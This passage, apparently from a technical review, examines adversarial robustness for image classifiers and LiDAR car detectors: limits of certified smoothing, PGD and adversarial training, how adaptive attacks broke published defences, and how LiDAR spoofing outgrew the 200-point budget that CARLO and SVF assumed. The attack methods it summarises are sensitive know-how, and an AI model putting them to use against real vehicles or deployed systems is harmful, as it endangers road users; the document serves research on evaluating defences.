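Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise distribution, including noise correlated between pixels. If the guarantee has to hold for every possible network and the attack is limited in an $\ell_q$ norm with $q$ above 2, the noise must grow with the size of the image. For the per-pixel limit ($\ell_\infty$), the standard deviation must grow as $\sqrt{d}$ in at least 99% of the image's $d$ values. They conclude that certifying an L2 radius and dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$ is almost the best that smoothing can do.

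*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) also covers every $q$ from 1 to infinity, and noise whose distribution changes from one input to another. Its result applies to certificates that use only the label probabilities. For the per-pixel limit, the radius again falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$, and for L1 and L2 it can't grow with $d$. The proof is for two classes, but the result also applies to current methods for many classes, which compare the leading class with one rival at a time.

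These theorems differ a lot in what they rule out for a picture of a given size. Suppose a designer wants to certify 8/255 on an ImageNet picture when the leading class has 99% of the votes and its rival 1%. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the results give the following noise levels:

| Kind of noise | Standard deviation needed |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, with the usual certificate | 5.2 |
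| Any independent, symmetric noise (Kumar and colleagues) | At least 1.7 |
| Any noise (Blum and colleagues) | At least 0.06 on average |

Independent noise won't work here because it would have to exceed the whole range from black to white. For noise in general, the proved minimum is 0.06, which is easily tolerable. Blum and colleagues' theorem shows how the required noise grows, but its constants are too loose to rule out an 8/255 certificate at this size.

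Yang and colleagues' theorem also assumes that two pictures at a distance of 1 or more remain distinguishable after the noise is added. This assumption is stronger than they suggest. By the per-pixel measure, two pictures are that far apart if a single value differs by the full range, and a classifier that tells cars from hedges can usually do without one pixel.

Larger pictures tolerate more noise, a point that *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) attributes to Cohen and colleagues, but this does not strengthen the guarantee per pixel. If a picture's width and height both double, four pixels cover the area that one did before. Averaging those four pixels halves the noise, so the designer can double $\sigma$. That doubles the L2 radius, but $\sqrt{d}$ also doubles, so their ratio stays the same. Even this requires the four pixels to show much the same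 thing. Engineers fit sharper cameras to vehicles partly to see a distant pedestrian who covers only a few pixels, and stronger noise would hide that detail.

A certificate can also use more information than the label probabilities. Yang and colleagues mention a method that does this but takes about 100 times as much computation. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing* describes another method, double sampling, which also measures the network's outputs under a second kind of noise. Its designers proved L2 radii that grow as $\sqrt{d}$, which would cancel the loss in the conversion. The extra measurement helps only if the network's outputs rule out the worst case that the ordinary certificate has to allow for.

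None of this weakens the certificates against stickers or injected points, which rely on masks and votes.

### Two scenes with the same reading

Suppose an attacker in one scene can produce exactly the reading that a different scene would give honestly. In scene 1 the road is clear, and in scene 2 a car is standing on it. With false echoes, the attacker in scene 1 makes the LiDAR record $r$, the honest reading of scene 2. No perception system $f$ that works from this reading can be right in both scenes:

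1. To be right in scene 2, the system needs $f(r) = \text{"car"}$.
2. To be right in scene 1 under attack, it needs $f(r) = \text{"clear"}$.
3. A function has only one value at $r$, so the system is wrong in one of the scenes.

The proof holds for any network, however it is trained and however much computing power is available. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the probabilities of being right in the two scenes can't add up to more than 1. The same reasoning explains why Fawzi and colleagues' state estimator needs enough sensors to still work if twice the number captured were removed.

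Real readings contain noise, so an attacker usually produces a similar range of readings rather than an identical one. Let $P$ be the distribution of readings in the attacked scene and $Q$ the distribution in the honest one. Their total variation distance, $\text{TV}(P, Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of readings. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any system,

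$$\Pr(\text{right in scene 1}) + \Pr(\text{right in scene 2}) \le 1 + \text{TV}(P, Q)$$

To see why, let $U$ be the set of readings for which the system reports a car. The system is right in scene 2 with probability $Q(U)$ and right in scene 1 with probability at most $1 - P(U)$. These probabilities add up to at most $1 + Q(U) - P(U)$, and $Q(U) - P(U)$ can't exceed the total variation distance. If that distance is 0.2, the probabilities add up to at most 1.2, so the system is wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two scenes. Blum and colleagues use the same distance in their proof, between a cloud of noisy copies and its shifted version.

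Defenders can currently exploit flaws in attackers' equipment. The phantoms that Sato and colleagues measured jumped nearer and farther between frames, which a parked car does not do. Over several sweeps, a phantom's readings may barely overlap with a real car's, in which case software could tell them apart. Steadier electronics would increase the overlap. The number of points is probably no longer the main obstacle for attackers, since they can already inject more points in a chosen shape than a nearby car returns. A convincing copy also needs accurate positions, plausible brightness and the right behaviour over time.

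The proof applies only to a given reading, so the defender can avoid it by changing what the system records. A redesigned LiDAR might reject the false echoes, or a radar might show that the road is clear, so that the attacker has to reproduce both sensors' readings at once. Maps and earlier frames also add to the information the attacker has to match. But if one attacker can imitate everything the system receives, the proof applies to the combined reading.

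A driving system can also report that it is unsure and slow down, instead of choosing between "car" and "clear". This option is tolerable in both scenes, but it lets the attacker make the vehicle slow down at will.

### When the right answer changes inside the budget

A budget can create a similar conflict in theory, even if no attacker could exploit it. A guarantee requires the same answer for every reading in $A(x)$. If some reading in that set shows a scene that needs a different answer, a system that is right at $x$ and meets the guarantee is wrong on that reading. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined such errors, in which the network keeps its answer when it should change it, and called the inputs invariance-based adversarial examples.

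In an extreme case, an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn any picture a uniform mid-grey. A network can't be certified at that limit for both a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8, because it would have to call the same grey picture a 3 and an 8. Similarly, if two pictures with different right answers are an L2 distance $D$ apart, they can't both have a certified radius of $D/2$ or more. Cullen and colleagues therefore warn that a certified radius means little on its own. Depending on the collection, a radius of 2 around one picture might contain every other picture or none of them.

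Budgets counted in LiDAR points have the same problem. Suppose a detector is guaranteed never to report a car on a clear road because of up to 200 false points. An attacker could use those points to copy the echoes of a real, distant car, which may return only a few dozen. To keep the guarantee, the detector has to ignore every real car that returns 200 points or fewer. That may be acceptable close to the vehicle, where an unobstructed car returns about 2,000 points, provided the software checks whether something is hiding part of the car. Farther away, the detector would miss real traffic. If the budget grew to 2,000 points, the detector would also have to ignore cars 5 metres ahead.

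A designer could try to exclude from $A(x)$ every reading whose right answer has changed. People can do this by eye for a handful of pictures, but doing it for the whole set would require a method that always gives the right answer, which is what the designer is trying to build. Cullen and colleagues describe some Lipschitz networks that instead give no answer in a strip between the classes, so they don't have to call the grey picture a 3 or an 8. But the strip has to widen as the budget grows, so these networks give no answer for more and more ordinary pictures.

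### What better methods could change

Exact proofs can keep getting faster with better verifiers and networks designed to suit them, because NP-completeness makes a method that is fast for every network unlikely but doesn't rule out fast methods for particular networks. Smoothing could improve if researchers find ways to use more than the label probabilities without much extra computation. They will only partly overcome the difficulty of writing down $A(x)$. They can describe today's attacks better with more careful experiments, and tighter proofs can cover a wider margin around those attacks, but nobody can measure equipment that hasn't been built yet.

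Better algorithms can't overcome the other two limits. Software can't recover a difference between scenes that the sensors didn't record, and no single answer is right on both sides of a real change in the scene. A designer who reaches either limit has to record something the attacker can't imitate, justify assuming a smaller attack budget, or settle for a cautious response such as slowing down. If a LiDAR's design stays fixed, attackers bring the first of these limits closer as they inject more points or place them more accurately.

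## What an attack test shows about a defence

Most defences come without a proof. Their designers attack the defended system, count how often it still gives the right answer, and publish that figure. For the same network, budget and test inputs, it is an upper limit on robust accuracy, just as certified accuracy is a lower one:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the strongest attack tried}$$

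Suppose a verifier certifies 400 of 1,000 pictures, and the best attack so far leaves 650 with the right label. Another team then runs a longer search and breaks 150 of the 250 pictures that were neither certified nor broken, which lowers the upper limit on robust accuracy from 65% to 50%. The network, the budget and the robust accuracy itself have not changed, so the published 65% was too high.

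Without a certificate, a defence's guaranteed accuracy under attack is zero. A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on a particular picture, because anyone can run the network on the altered version and see the wrong label. A failed attack could mean that the picture is safe or that the search for a harmful alteration was poor, so the value of a test depends on how well its designers searched.

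### Projected gradient descent

Most searches follow the network's own slopes. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), works as follows:

1. Add a small random change to the picture, within the budget.
2. Calculate the loss, a number that rises as the network becomes less confident of the right label.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a slight increase in each pixel value.
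4. Move every value by a fixed step, upwards if that raises the loss and downwards if it lowers it.
5. Pull back any value that has moved further from the original than the budget allows. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then check the label.

For a limit on each pixel value, each round changes the perturbation $\delta$ to

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{proj}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta), y))\big)$$

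where $\alpha$ is the step size, $L$ the loss and $y$ the right label. Engineers use the same kind of gradient to train networks, but they adjust the weights instead of the picture.

The toy network from the section on certificates outputs the gap between two inputs. The attacker can move each input between 0.4 and 0.6, and the alarm goes off at an output of 0.3. An attack that started from the recorded reading of 0.5 and 0.5 wouldn't move, because most software treats the slope of relu at zero as zero. From a random start at 0.52 and 0.49, a step of 0.05 gives 0.57 and 0.44. The next step gives 0.62 and 0.39, which the projection pulls back to 0.60 and 0.40. The output is now 0.2, and no further step can raise it. The linear bounds had already proved that 0.2 is the maximum, so the failed attack correctly suggests that the alarm can't be set off. Without that proof, the attack result would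 show only that one search had stopped at 0.2.

In a large network, a search can stop at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, as the attack on Apollo often did. Testers therefore repeat the search from several random starts.

### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training uses the same search to build a defence. The aim is to find weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even on the worst picture within the budget:

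$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted changes and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pictures. For each batch of pictures, the training software runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights so the network does better on the altered pictures. It then attacks the updated network using the next batch.

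Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten PGD steps of 2/255 each within a budget of 8/255. They estimated that a training step took about nine times the usual compute.

PGD only approximates the maximum in the formula, so the trained network has no guarantee. If the approximation is poor, the training can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for fast versions of adversarial training, which save time by using a single large step. At a budget of 12/255, the simplest version produced a network that withstood the one-step attack but nothing stronger. It labelled 80.23% of unaltered pictures correctly, but its accuracy was 0% under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that most researchers now use as the standard test.

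### Defences that failed under better attacks

Most early tested defences failed. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018, they and Anish Athalye showed that several newer defences had only made the gradient useless to an attacker. Adversarial examples still existed, and the team found them by approximating the gradient in other ways.

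Designers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences and broke every one without enlarging the budget. Almost all of these defences had already undergone some adaptive testing, yet most were no more robust than a baseline network. Well-known techniques were enough to break them, and the team's attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

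Tramèr and colleagues picked each of the thirteen defences to illustrate an idea rather than at random, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period would have failed. But they reported on every defence they selected, so they didn't leave out any that survived.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, had a weakness that its jagged loss made hard to find. In each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer's two largest outputs are 5.1 and 5.0, and the network keeps only one. A tiny change to the picture can reverse their order, and the next layer then receives something quite different. The loss therefore consists of tiny plateaus with jumps between them. A gradient describes only the plateau where it is computed, so it is almost useless for finding where the loss is higher a little further away.

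The designers had combined this with adversarial training and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They had tested it with PGD of at most 40 steps and with harmful pictures made for a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps of PGD, which seemed to find harmful pictures only by chance. They then averaged the slope over 20,000 random shifts of the picture before each step, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0.16%. This attack takes about two million evaluations of the network per picture, but it needs no larger change to the picture than the original test did.

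A detector called The Odds are Odd failed for a different reason: the attacks in its test left a trace that other attacks need not leave. Let $g_i(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class over a rival class $i$, measured in the network's raw scores. The detector adds random noise to the picture many times and calculates how much of the lead disappears on average:

$$g_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\big[g_i(x+\text{noise})\big]$$

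If noise shrinks the predicted class's lead over any rival class by too much, the defence rejects the picture. PGD pushes the loss as far as it can, so its pictures have an abnormally large lead to lose. Attacks that look for the smallest harmful change stop just past the boundary between two classes, where the lead is small but noise easily reverses it. Both kinds of picture fail the check, and the designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

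An attacker doesn't have to produce either kind. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary picture of another class and altered the attacked picture until the network gave both nearly the same scores. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a version that used ten sources of noise and more computation. When they also made the scores match under noise, the detector caught none of the attacks, and the network was wrong every time.

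### Adversarially trained networks have held up better

Plain adversarial training is an exception to this record of failed defences, as its measured robustness has dropped very little under later attacks. The best evidence comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every network it accepts. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including improved versions of PGD and a search that uses only the network's outputs. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail on it. The attacks set their step sizes automatically, so a defence's designers can't weaken the test by choosing bad ones.

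RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has reported for each network, which can come from an adaptive attack. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leader at 8/255 was Bartoldson and colleagues' network, whose AutoAttack accuracy and lowest reported accuracy were both 73.71%. For a network from 2020, the lowest reported accuracy was 65.87%, compared with 65.88% under AutoAttack.

A network's score may be unchanged only because nobody has attacked it again. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues' 2018 network scores 44.04% on both a copy of the leaderboard from about late 2020 and the 2026 version, which on its own proves little. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) is more informative because it reports a new attack on leading networks for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the top network's score fell from 42.67% to 42.66%, or one picture in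 10,000, and another network's score fell by six pictures.

Additions to adversarially trained networks have a much worse record. The table gives four cases in which designers added a component meant to make such a network more robust. MeanSparse removes small variations from the network's intermediate values, and the neural ODE replaces part of the network with a differential equation.

| Addition and test pictures | Original network, strongest known attack | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, strongest known attack |
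|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the present leader, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the leader, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE on a 2021 network, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Adding MeanSparse or the neural ODE to a network seems to help under AutoAttack, but under the strongest known attack each network does slightly worse than it did without the addition. For MeanSparse, the attackers used a 2018 technique that replaces a non-smooth component with a smooth one when calculating the gradient. For the neural ODE, they reused adversarial images made for the original network. Without these adaptive attacks, MeanSparse would be first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

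The leaderboard's entry rules also make its figures more stable than figures for defences in general. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues restrict *RobustBench* to networks that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation while classifying. They explain that defences which break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. The figures are good evidence about ordinary adversarially trained networks, but AutoAttack may badly overestimate the robustness of a defence that the rules exclude.

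The gap between PGD and AutoAttack scores also depends on the training method. *Catastrophic Overfitting* reports a faster form of adversarial training that scored 51.31% against 50-step PGD at 8/255 but 42.43% under AutoAttack. For the larger networks that Bartoldson and colleagues studied, the two scores usually differed by only about one percentage point.

### How far adversarial training can go

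Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% partly by training on 300 million generated pictures. CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training pictures. They wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem, so they trained many networks of different sizes and fitted a formula to the loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the remaining symbols are constants. This version of the formula applies to generated pictures of perfect quality. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow, but $E$ remains, which limits accuracy to about 90%. Reaching that limit would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time.

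To find out why there should be a ceiling, three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best network. They judged 727 invalid, because too few of the four had recognised the original object. Some of these showed nothing clear, and in others most of the people made the same mistake as the network. A change of 8/255 therefore seems to be enough to alter the right answer for about 7% of the test set. This is the conflict within the budget described earlier, and it makes a perfect score on this test impossible.

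Assuming people would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the formula. The agreement is suggestive, but all three people belonged to the research team, and the attack was designed to fool a network. The ceiling also comes from extrapolating far beyond any network the team trained.

Leaving out the 727 pictures raises the network's score to 79.49%. That figure is slightly too high, because the team looked for invalid pictures only among the network's mistakes. An attacked picture that no longer showed a horse still counted as a success if the network answered "horse".

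Progress on the leaderboard has stopped since then. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks at this budget, none published after 2024. The cause may be the cost of training or a loss of interest as much as a technical limit. Later work also uses other tests, which makes progress harder to follow. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, but for its own results it runs only three of AutoAttack's four attacks, with 40 steps instead of 100, on a quarter of the test pictures. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* finds that a tenfold increase in network size lowers attack success by about 13.4% on average, compared with about 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data. Its attacks include random changes and masks that don't use the network's gradient, so these gains can't be compared with AutoAttack results.

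### The measured gap between proofs and tests

The inequality bounds robust accuracy on both sides only if someone has certified and attacked the same network at the same budget. RobustBench has one such entry, a small network from 2020 trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a verifier certified 32.24% of the pictures, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%. Only 40 pictures in 10,000 are undecided, so a better attack could hardly change the result. However, the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

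The table compares this network with the leader and adds two results for an L2 radius of 0.5. The smoothing result comes from Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), and the tested result is the best that Croce and colleagues list at that radius.

| Network | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for verification | 8/255 per value | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% |
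| Bartoldson and colleagues | 8/255 per value | 93.68% | None listed | 73.71% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | L2 radius of 0.5 | 86.6% | 57.0% | None listed |
| Best tested network | L2 radius of 0.5 | 95.54% | None listed | 84.97% |

At 8/255, the best tested accuracy is more than 41 points above the certified accuracy of the verifiable network. At an L2 radius of 0.5, the difference is about 28 points. These differences show what a designer currently gives up for a proof. Because they compare different networks, they don't show how much of the tested accuracy would disappear under a perfect attack. The network with the best tested accuracy is probably far more robust than the verifiable network, since later attacks have lowered its measured accuracy only slightly, but only the verifiable network has a proven lower limit above zero on its accuracy under attack.

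In May 2026, Dhar and colleagues compared certified and tested accuracy for a single design, which combines noise with layers of limited sensitivity. On a collection of chest X-rays, its certified accuracy was up to 41.4% at an L2 radius of 1, and its accuracy under a shortened AutoAttack at 8/255 per value was 86.9%. The two figures are for different limits on the attacker's changes, so the 45.5-point difference doesn't measure the gap between the accuracy that can be proved and the true accuracy.

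But the two figures use different budgets. The inequality holds across budgets only if the certified set contains every reading that the test allows. The 8/255 limit allows an L2 change of about 12 on a colour picture 224 pixels square, so a certificate with a radius of 1 doesn't cover most of the pictures the test could use. The L2 budget also allows a large change to a single pixel, which the 8/255 test rules out. Neither set contains the other, so the certified figure could be higher than the tested one without contradiction. Dhar and colleagues give this mismatch as one reason the gap widens for larger changes.

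On CIFAR-10's smaller pictures, the same limit allows an L2 change of about 1.74. The only radius Dhar and colleagues report that covers this change is 2, where they certify at most 12.5% of pictures.

Even the 12.5% is doubtful as a lower limit. It comes from noise of 0.5. At that level, ordinary smoothing can't certify a radius of 2 from 100,000 noisy copies, so the figure presumably depends on the network's limited sensitivity. Dhar and colleagues state that each block of layers, and a stack of blocks, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. But Lipschitz constants multiply when blocks are stacked, so two blocks can have a constant of 4 and three a constant of 8. Unless something else in the design prevents this, radii that depend on the overall constant of 2 are too large.

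### What makes a test believable

Without a proof, an attack test is only as good as the evidence that the search for successful attacks was thorough. An adaptive attack gives better evidence than a standard one, but calling an attack adaptive isn't enough. Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, though that was in 2020, before AI agents could write attack code.

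Some simple checks can show when an attack is searching poorly. If the attack's budget is large enough to turn any picture grey, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If it stays higher, the attack is missing harmful pictures that certainly exist. Running the attack for longer, or from more starting points, should also eventually make little difference. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeated runs can often cut accuracy by 10% or more. An attacker who knows the whole network should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs, so a black-box attack that does better is a sign that the gradients are useless. *Auto-ART* (2026) runs this and similar comparisons automatically before the main test. Even if a defence passes all these checks, an attack that nobody has thought of may still break it.

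Published code lets other people look for that attack. All thirteen designers had released their code or supplied it on request, and reading it sometimes revealed details the paper didn't mention. One defence took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic but made the gradients unstable on a computer. Removing the step broke the defence.

Independent attackers matter because designers have little reason to keep searching once their defence appears to work. Every drop in the table of additions came from an attack stronger than the standard test. Another team had separately found almost the same attack on The Odds are Odd, and every designer who replied to Tramèr and colleagues accepted that the team's attack worked. In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues similarly reported that adaptive attacks on language models defeated defences that had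 looked strong in their designers' own tests. Papers on broken defences usually describe only the attack that worked, but failed attacks would be just as useful to know about, since a figure that has held up under ten serious attempts deserves more trust than one that nobody has challenged.

Sample size also matters, though it is the easier problem. The leader's score of 73.71% on 10,000 pictures has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Croce and colleagues' demonstration uses 50 pictures, and the network scores 58% under PGD and 52% under part of AutoAttack, a difference of three pictures.

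The result of an attack test applies only within the budget, however good the search. The same demonstration includes 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, which changes pixels by far more than 8/255. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, compared with between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training does help on average across other kinds of disturbance, such as noise and blur, but road cameras will encounter fog more often than PGD attacks. Tests of LiDAR defences have the same limit.

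## How LiDAR spoofing passed the 200-point limit that defences assumed

In 2020, Sun and colleagues built two defences, CARLO and SVF, on the assumption that an attacker could add at most 200 false points, within 10 degrees, to the output of a VLP-16 LiDAR. CARLO cut the average success rate of the team's own attack from about 80% to 5.5%, and SVF cut it to 2.3%. By 2023, attackers could inject thousands of points into the same LiDAR. But most newer LiDARs prevent attackers from arranging the points in a chosen shape, and the attacks that work best on them erase real objects instead of adding false ones.

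### Looking for points behind a car

Both defences rely on cars being solid. A real car stops nearly all the laser beams that reach it, so the LiDAR records very little behind it. An attacker who injects 60 false points changes the readings of only 60 beams. The other beams aimed at the fake car still hit the road or wall behind it, but the detectors of the time did not use those readings to check whether the car was real.

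CARLO checks each box after the detector has reported it, so the detector itself can stay as it is. It calculates the share of points that lie behind the box:

$$g = \frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{all points in the directions that the box covers}}$$

In a simplified example, a car should block 2,000 beams that would otherwise hit something farther away. If the car is real, it blocks every beam and $g$ is 0. If it is a fake made of 200 false points, the other 1,800 beams return points from behind it and $g$ is 90%. With 1,500 false points, only 500 do, and $g$ falls to 25%.

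Real cars don't score exactly 0, because a few beams get through and the detector's box never fits perfectly. Sun and colleagues calculated $g$ for the cars in their KITTI training data and for 600 artificial attack patterns. The two groups' values didn't overlap when the boxes were exact, but they did when the boxes had realistic errors, mainly because some points on the road then counted as lying behind the car.

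CARLO therefore uses $g$ only for the clear cases. For the rest, it divides the box into cubes 25 centimetres wide and marks as empty any that a laser beam crossed on its way to a point. A real car's surface blocks the beams from most of its interior, whereas beams cross most of the box around a phantom. This check separated real cars from false ones even when the boxes had errors, but it took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, compared with 5 for $g$. Using it only for doubtful boxes brought the average down to 8.5 milliseconds.

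SVF (sequential view fusion) instead changes the detector so that it also uses the view from the sensor's position. Most detectors use the points' 3D positions or a view from above. In both, a partly hidden car can be several metres from the vehicle hiding it, so a network may never learn that the vehicle in front is why the car has missing points. From the sensor's position, the two vehicles appear side by side, and a phantom's few points are scattered among background points.

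Sun and colleagues rebuilt two existing designs that give a detector both views, but the attack worked as well as before because the networks still relied mainly on the 3D positions. In SVF, a separate network receives only the sensor's own view and scores each point by how likely it is to belong to a vehicle. The detector then receives the 3D points with these scores attached. SVF requires retraining and slightly reduces accuracy. For PointPillars, a widely used detector, average precision on moderately difficult KITTI cars fell from 76.9% to 74.1%.

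The team also trained ordinary detectors on examples of the attack. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% on one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% on another, and both became much worse at finding real cars that were hard to see.

### How well the 2020 tests supported the defences

With the full 200 points, the attack fooled the undefended detectors more than 95% of the time. CARLO cut this to under 9.5% and SVF to under 4.5%. The headline averages are lower because they include attacks with fewer points. At least 99.5% of the boxes CARLO rejected were false, and the real cars it rejected were all at least 40 metres away. It also removed some errors that no attacker had caused, such as a flower bed labelled as a vehicle.

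Sun and colleagues then tested adaptive attacks. Against CARLO, they searched for patterns that the detector would report as a car in the smallest possible box, because a small box contains less visibly empty space. Against SVF, they searched for patterns that would raise the scores from the sensor's-view network. Neither search succeeded. The average score of the false points stayed below 0.2, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles.

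These searches, though, could only rotate a whole pattern around the vehicle and move it nearer or farther, which barely changes the size of the box. Sun and colleagues give this as the reason the attack on CARLO failed. Equipment that can place points individually would allow a much wider search within the same 200-point budget. The search against SVF was also reused from the 2019 attack on Apollo, and Tramèr and colleagues criticised this kind of reuse in tests of image defences.

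Nearly all the tests were also digital. The team added computed patterns to KITTI recordings and produced only two finely controlled patterns with a real laser, one of 140 points and one of 47. Sun and colleagues measured the 200-point limit on a 16-beam VLP-16, but KITTI was recorded with a 64-beam LiDAR. Two hundred points are a much smaller share of the points that the denser sensor records from a car, so more points remain behind the phantom and CARLO can detect it more easily.

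Sun and colleagues describe the main limitation of both defences as "the lack of guarantees" and warn that they may stop working as attackers gain capability. They argue that if an attacker could inject around 1,500 points matching those of a real vehicle, no software working on the point cloud could tell the difference, and the car should brake hard to be safe. The 1,500-point figure is an informal estimate.

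### From 10 points to thousands

The table shows how many points researchers had injected into a VLP-16 by synchronising their laser with the sensor.

| Year | Attack | False points | Horizontal angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Shin and colleagues | About 10 | Not reported here |
| 2019 | Cao and colleagues | About 60 reliably | 8° |
| 2020 | Sun and colleagues | 200 | 10° |
| 2023 | Physical removal attack (Cao, Bhupathiraju and others) | About 4,000 | Not reported here |
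| 2024 | Sato and colleagues | Over 6,000 | Over 80° |

The table leaves out the 2015 relay attack, which could already inject at least 200 points, but only behind the attacker's device. The 2024 figure comes from a study that Sato and colleagues first posted in 2023.

The attack replaced 6,523 points, close to the most that the VLP-16 can record in that direction. With 16 beams and a measurement every 0.2 degrees, an 83-degree sector contains about 6,600 points. A stronger laser could widen the sector but could hardly add points within it. The VLP-16 itself now limits the number of spoofed points more than the attacker does.

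The study also showed that sunlight need not limit spoofing, so defenders cannot rely on it for protection. The 2023 removal attack had worked less well outdoors, with about 2,500 points at night and 1,600 by day, and its designers blamed the sunlight. Sato and colleagues injected between 6,514 and 7,950 points outdoors in daylight, more than they had managed indoors. They suspect that the earlier team's optics were poorly adjusted.

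These point counts are enough to imitate a complete car. A VLP-16 takes at most about 1,200 measurements across 15 degrees, so a vehicle that wide can return no more points than that. At distances of up to 10 metres, the attack replaced 87% to 99% of the measurements in the affected sector. If it replaced the same share of the beams pointed at the phantom, CARLO's $g$ would be about 1% to 13%, far below the 90% in the 200-point example.

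Sato and colleagues conclude that attackers no longer need to exploit a detector's failure to notice missing points. CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher (which looks for the empty "shadow" behind an object) all assume that an attacker can't inject a complete and accurate car, so Sato and colleagues infer that these defences can be ineffective. But they did not test any of them against their patterns. Results from the 2022 Frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues can't confirm or refute the inference either, because that attack used only about 200 points.

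A direct test would add full car patterns, with the measured position errors, to recordings from a VLP-16 and run the defences on them. The calculation above suggests that CARLO would accept many of these spoofed cars. The result for SVF is harder to predict, because its scores come from a trained network and might depend on details the attacker has not copied, such as brightness.

### How newer LiDARs limit false objects

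The argument against CARLO applies to fewer vehicles than the point counts suggest, because in the same study chosen-pattern injection worked on only one of the seven LiDARs, the VLP-16 from 2016. Its successor, the VLP-32c, fires two lasers at once, so one false pulse always creates two points at the same distance. The other five sensors vary the timing of their pulses or mark them.

Timing randomisation prevents an attacker from predicting when the LiDAR will fire its next pulse. A false echo has to arrive at a precise delay after the pulse, and an error of 10 nanoseconds moves the false point by 1.5 metres. Manufacturers added the feature to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with one another, but it also scatters the points of a fake car along the beams, so they may no longer look like a car.

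To find out how much this helps, Sato and colleagues simulated the scatter for five LiDARs and ran several detectors on the results. For five detectors trained on KITTI, attack success fell from between 80% and 100% without randomisation to between 16% and 34% on average with it. The benefit depended heavily on the training data, as the results for PointPillars show:

| Recordings used for training | No randomisation | Timing randomisation | Randomisation and fingerprinting |
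|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% | 38% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% | 33% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% | 5% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The detectors trained on the Lyft and nuScenes recordings detected a car even when only 10 random points of it remained, so scattering the points hardly affected detection. The study's lenient standard for success probably favoured the attacker here.

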